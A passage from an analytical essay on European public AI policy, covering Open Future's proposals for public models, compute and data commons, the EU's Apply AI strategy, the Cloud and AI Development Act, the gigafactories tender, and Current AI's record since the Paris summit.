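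These positions are partly compatible. Staying close behind the best models is cheaper than building the best one, because latecomers can copy published methods and distil existing models. Sieker and colleagues also want to fill a gap in openness more than in capability, so a somewhat weaker model that outsiders could fully inspect would still offer something new.

But the white paper's analysis of DeepSeek suggests that a capstone model would not be cheap. It concludes that developing a state-of-the-art model requires computing power comparable to that of the major commercial laboratories. A government can build that capacity over many years or rent it from the companies in the meantime. If it rents, its flagship public model will be at level 5, with low public control over compute.

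The white paper also acknowledges that a model built from scratch can quickly become obsolete, which makes large public investments hard to justify. It proposes spreading the risk by also investing in small models and skilled people. This is sensible, but it protects only the rest of the programme, because the capstone model would still have to be replaced repeatedly to stay near the frontier. Ai2 has worked at about that pace. *Olmo 3* announced the new flagship that followed OLMo 2 in November 2025, and Ai2 had an update ready within a month. Its latest fully open release is a set of much smaller models with at most 2.7 billion parameters, according to its 30 November 2026 post, *Introducing Olmicro*. A government that wants a capstone model should therefore budget for a permanent laboratory.

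Deployment would add to the cost, but the white paper's recommendations expressly leave out its economics, on the grounds that they depend on local conditions. The paper does cite an estimate that ChatGPT cost up to $700,000 a day to run in 2023. That is about $255 million a year, well over half of Current AI's starting fund. A public model would probably have far fewer users, and some could run it on their own machines, but most schools and small public offices, the kind of users public AI is supposed to serve, could not.

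These costs give weight to the objection from Bettina Stark-Watzinger, the German research minister, that no state could match corporate investment. Her ministry had promised nearly €500 million for AI in 2024, as the news service Science|Business reported in *Germany promises huge boost in artificial intelligence research funding and European coordination* (2023). That year, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Apple and similar companies spent about $218 billion on physical infrastructure, roughly 400 times as much. The comparison is loose, because the German money also paid for professorships and training, and not all the corporate money went into AI. But the gap has probably grown since. Five of the largest technology companies invested about $342 billion in AI and data centres in 2025, according to Data & Society (2026).

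Open Future had replied to the minister that leaving AI to companies assumes they are able and willing to serve the public. It cited private social media platforms, which it said had failed as public spaces. It also argued that companies looking for the fastest and cheapest option will not always want diverse and transparent training data. This is a good argument that public money is necessary, but it does not show that governments can afford enough.

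The white paper responds to that second point by arguing that governments don't have to match anyone's spending if they start from particular public needs. A later summary, Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Public AI Policy Brief*, calls this a shift from a "supply-driven AI race" to a "demand-driven approach". This argument works well for datasets, software and small language models, because a Catalan model or a health dataset can be useful however much Microsoft spends. It works much less well for the capstone model, whose required capability rises with every advance the companies make.

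## European policy and Current AI's record since the summit

The European Commission was already planning to spend heavily on AI, so Open Future's best chance of turning its programme into policy was in Brussels. From April 2025, it responded to each of the Commission's main AI proposals, usually asking what the money was for.

It twice measured them against the Paris Charter on AI in the Public Interest, which came out of the summit. The charter calls for open public goods and infrastructure, "providing an alternative to existing market concentration". The charter is closer to Open Future's aims than the summit's main declaration is.

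### The AI Continent Action Plan and Apply AI

The Commission published its AI Continent Action Plan on 9 April 2025. It covered computing power, data, skills, adoption and lighter regulation, and raised the budget for the AI Factories from €2 billion to €10 billion. Tarkowski responded the next day in Open Future's *From AI Factories to Public Value* (2025). He thought the plan came close to a public AI strategy but lacked a commitment to an open flagship model and an orchestrating institution beyond an observatory inside the Commission's AI Office. He raised both gaps again in his later talk. He also asked for a European Knowledge Commons, a central platform for sharing data that former Italian prime minister Enrico Letta had proposed. And he wanted public bodies to give better terms to public interest uses, such as open source AI, when they buy or hand out computing power.

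The Commission then consulted on Apply AI, its strategy for getting companies and public bodies to use AI. Open Future's *Submission to the European Commission’s Consultation on the Apply AI Initiative* (2025) proposed three principles: support for and use of public AI infrastructure, sustainability, and "purposeful" deployment, by which Open Future meant that public bodies should adopt AI only where there was clear evidence of a benefit.

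The finished strategy, published on 8 October 2025, partly met the first principle. It announced a Frontier AI Initiative to develop advanced European models and linked it to the AI Factories and gigafactories. Tarkowski welcomed this in Open Future's *Purpose, Not Power* (2025), because Europe had until then been paying for computing power without being clear about its purpose. But only some of the strategy's eleven sector programmes mentioned open source, and Tarkowski found the United States' AI action plan clearer on the subject. According to Open Future's timeline of EU measures, *AI Continent Action Plan*, the Commission's Henna Virkkunen did argue when presenting the strategy that Europe should favour its own open source products.

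The Commission went nearly the opposite way on the second principle, with an "AI first policy" that encouraged organisations to build AI into their work. According to Tarkowski, the strategy did not address the third principle. He also warned that European models would take years to arrive, and that schools and ministries told to adopt AI would meanwhile buy it from the dominant companies.

### Procurement and the Cloud and AI Development Act

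Public purchasing could reduce that risk, and it was one of two subjects of Open Future's *Response to the EC Consultation on the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2025). Open Future asked the Commission to favour cloud providers based in the EU and, "more importantly", committed to open standards, portable data and democratic governance. It also proposed that community-run infrastructure be able to compete for contracts when it met the requirements. Finally, it called for rules separating companies' infrastructure business from the applications they sell on top of it, so that a cloud provider could not use its position in one market to dominate the other.

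Open Future also wanted every data centre supported under the Act to disclose its energy mix, water use and materials, and investment to be tied to the EU's goal of climate-neutral data centres by 2030. It asked for all this in a binding regulation because voluntary measures would leave each country to take its own approach.

The Commission did choose a regulation, which it proposed on 3 June 2026. The proposal addresses a shortage of data centres and Europe's dependence on a few foreign cloud companies, according to Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026). It includes an "open source first" principle for procurement and four assurance levels for cloud sovereignty, as the law firm Jones Day's *European Commission’s Proposed Cloud Sovereignty Framework Creates New Compliance Tiers* (2026) explains. The procurement principle is the closest match between Open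 Future's requests and the Commission's later proposals. Its value will depend on how buyers combine it with the sovereignty levels, because a European supplier can lock in its customers as firmly as an American one.

None of this is law yet. The Irish government has been collecting views on the proposal, according to the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment's *Public consultation on the European Commission proposal*. The wider package that contains the Act aims for €200 billion for data centres by 2036 and €2 billion over seven years for open source. Open Future's *European Technological Sovereignty Package* (2026) points out that such figures are mostly targets for money to be mobilised.

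### A levy on AI and a commons for books

Most of these requests concerned how governments should spend money. In *Beyond AI and copyright*, Keller (2025) proposed raising it through a levy on commercial AI systems trained on publicly available information. Tarkowski's data governance paper had listed levies among several options, and Keller built his argument around one. He thinks generative AI is concentrating control over knowledge while weakening the institutions that produce it. The proceeds would go to creators and rights holders, public service media, cultural heritage institutions, open content platforms and public AI systems. Because the levy would operate outside copyright, it could fund volunteer projects such as Wikipedia, which give their content away.

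The levy would make the companies that benefit from the commons help pay for its upkeep, and could give public AI income that does not depend on annual budgets. But public AI would have to share the proceeds with four other groups, some with much stronger lobbies. Open Future has also not pressed the idea consistently, since its main 2026 policy brief does not mention a levy.

Keller also wrote the outline for a European Books Data Commons, which Open Future published on 20 November 2025. Libraries would govern a shared infrastructure that gave AI developers central access to digitised books. Open Future says a later study found that European libraries could build such a dataset from public domain books in many languages. The proposal is more practical than most in the campaign because many libraries have already scanned their books and it does not require buying a supercomputer first. When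 Open Future welcomed Common Corpus, however, it conceded that public domain collections lack contemporary information. A model trained only on old books would contain little information about modern medicine or law, so a books commons can supplement other training data but not replace it.

Open Future's *Submission to the public consultation on the European Data Union Strategy* (2025) argued that the innovators the Commission wanted to help included more than businesses, and proposed a European Data Commons. The strategy that followed in November 2025 promised new high-quality datasets and "data labs" inside the AI Factories to connect data holders with developers. It did not specify whether those labs would run a commons or mainly serve start-ups.

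### The January 2026 brief

Open Future and Bertelsmann Stiftung published *European Public AI* on 13 January 2026. In it, Tarkowski and Sieker (2026) applied the white paper's programme to the EU's plans. By their estimate, Europe had little to build on, since only two of the 33 AI models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations by June 2025 were European, both from Mistral. They also thought the EU had been spending on the wrong layer. Its main model project, OpenEuroLLM, received nearly €40 million over three years, about a hundredth of the cost of one gigafactory. An earlier competition gave four companies €1 million and eight million hours of computing time, provided they published their findings or released their models under a licence for non-commercial use. Such a licence is not open source in the usual sense, which allows any use.

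The brief's main requests were:

- **Compute.** The Commission should make public AI an explicit priority of the AI Factories and gigafactories. The gigafactories should serve many clients, store open datasets and models permanently, and run public models for users as well as train them.
- **Models.** The Frontier AI Initiative should produce a family of permanently open, democratically governed foundation models, along with voice, translation and specialised scientific models. Public money should also maintain the software libraries and benchmarks that they need.
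- **Data.** The data labs should look after a European data commons. The Commission should confirm that the copyright exceptions for text and data mining cover AI training, and that research organisations may share the datasets they prepare under them.

The white paper required open training data, but the brief's request for models requires open code, architecture and parameters, with datasets open "wherever possible" and documented otherwise. This concession is sensible, because a European model trained only on openly licensed text would start well behind its rivals. However, it means the flagship model Open Future is requesting could fail to meet the white paper's standard.

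The earlier problem with the capstone model also recurs. Tarkowski and Sieker want "state of the art" models but accept that matching the best commercial systems may be neither feasible nor desirable. They suggest pooling chips, data and software with countries such as Britain, Canada, South Korea, Brazil and India, which would spread the cost but make democratic control harder to arrange.

The brief's approach is based on the view that AI is a "normal technology" whose effects on society are far-reaching but gradual. If that is right, Europe has time to build institutions and identify needs before it builds a flagship model. But if models keep improving quickly, a flagship model could be outdated before the institution meant to govern it exists. The brief does not plan for that possibility.

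### The gigafactories

Open Future's *Who Controls Europe's AI Future?*, published on 9 February 2026, traced what had happened to the money announced in Paris. Gigafactories had been promised €20 billion, but the regulation that made EU support possible in January 2026 provided up to €4.12 billion. It capped the EU's share at 17% of the cost of a site's computing infrastructure, required participating states to contribute at least as much as the EU, and left the rest of that cost and all running costs to private partners.

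Open Future worried mainly that the gigafactories would lack demand. Very large data centres usually depend on a few customers that need enormous computing power, and Europe has almost no AI laboratories of that size. The gigafactories might stand half empty, or rent their capacity to the American companies whose dominance they were supposed to reduce. Open Future asked the EU to concentrate its investment on two or three sectors, where it could deliberately build demand, instead of the eleven in Apply AI.

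The Commission opened the competition at the end of July, as Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026) reported. It wants up to four sites with at least 75,000 advanced AI chips each and three with at least 100,000, for a total investment of about €30 billion. Zuzanna Warso writes in Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) that the EU will not help pay for construction. Instead, it and the member states will promise to buy computing time once a site is running, which gives investors some guaranteed income. The EU has committed €1 billion to these purchases, about 3% of the total investment. Another €4 billion depends on a post-2027 budget that member states have yet to agree.

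The tender also confirmed the worry about demand. It allows the largest cloud companies to act as anchor customers, and the services they run on a site may be exempt from the general sovereignty conditions. According to the Commission's impact assessment, Amazon, Microsoft and Google will account for around 65% of European demand for data centres by 2028. Bidders must, however, present a plan to attract a broader range of customers over time.

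The Commission attached conditions to its money, as Open Future had long asked. An EU-controlled company must lead each consortium, the site must be in the EU, core technical operations must stay there, and bidders must plan for a European software stack by the fourth year. But the conditions that Warso describes are about location and control, and none requires the users of a gigafactory to publish a model or a dataset, the sort of rule the white paper proposed as "conditional computing". Public authorities will get a guaranteed share of computing time and could still reserve it for open projects.

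Warso ends by questioning whether Europe should be building gigafactories at all. That goes further than the January brief, which proposed using them for public models. The two positions are hard to combine because a family of models near the frontier needs a great deal of computing power. Tarkowski and Sieker reply that strong open models need much less than the leading American ones, which may be true, but they give no estimate. The Next Web (2026) describes the counterargument to critics of gigafactories, which is that European start-ups have nowhere to train at scale without large sites.

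Investors have hesitated as well. Bids were originally due on 12 November, but nobody had submitted one by late October, and the Commission extended the deadline to 3 December (Economía Digital, *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA*, 2026). Consortia of this size often file at the last moment, so the lack of early bids does not prove failure. In mid-November, Nokia, the telecoms operator Telia and three other companies announced a joint bid for a site in the Nordic and Baltic region (Stan, *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory*, 2026).

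Europe's publicly owned supercomputers are much further along than the gigafactories. JUPITER, in Germany, is among the ten most powerful in the world, and a second machine of its class, Alice Recoque, is due in 2027, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026). By late 2025 the EU had also selected 19 AI Factories, the largest of which will have up to 25,000 AI chips (Tarkowski and Sieker). The supercomputers and AI Factories are therefore a more realistic option for an open project that needs computing power soon.

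### What public models have achieved

The best European example of the white paper's approach is Apertus, a language model from Switzerland, which is outside the EU. The universities EPFL and ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released it in September 2025, in versions with 8 and 70 billion parameters. They published its parameters, training code and data, and trained it on Alps, a public supercomputer. It would belong at level 6 of the gradient of publicness, alongside Spain's Alia. Together with Ai2's Olmo 3, released two months later, it shows that public and non-profit teams can produce complete, inspectable models at a useful size.

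Models that outsiders can fully inspect, such as Apertus, are still well short of a capstone model. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of text. Apertus was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so its larger version took roughly 6 × 10^24 operations. Tarkowski and Sieker set the threshold for large models at 10^25, which OpenAI's GPT-4 had crossed by March 2023. Computing power is an imperfect guide to ability, since newer methods get more out of each operation, but fully inspectable models are probably still weaker as a group than open-weight models such as DeepSeek's.

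### Current AI after its launch

Current AI has taken a different approach from the EU. Led by Ayah Bdeir, founder of the electronics company littleBits, it worked with Bhashini, the Indian government's language technology programme, on a language device, which they showed at the AI summit in Delhi in February 2026. The device fits Current AI's launch promise to support linguistic diversity. But it is an application, the layer the white paper mostly left out, and does not by itself add to the supply of public compute, open datasets or open models. It also doesn't show how much of the $400 million announced in Paris Current AI has received or spent.

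Current AI may be connected to Open Future through Wikipedia. Open Future lists Mosaic, a project in which several organisations study the effects of AI on Wikimedia, among its work on public AI. The entry does not name a funder, so it is not evidence of a grant from Current AI.

Even with the full $400 million, Current AI would have to leave large-scale computing to others. The Commission estimates that a single gigafactory will cost at least €4 billion to €5 billion, more than ten times as much. Stargate, the project of OpenAI and its partners, is 1,250 times the size of Current AI's $400 million.
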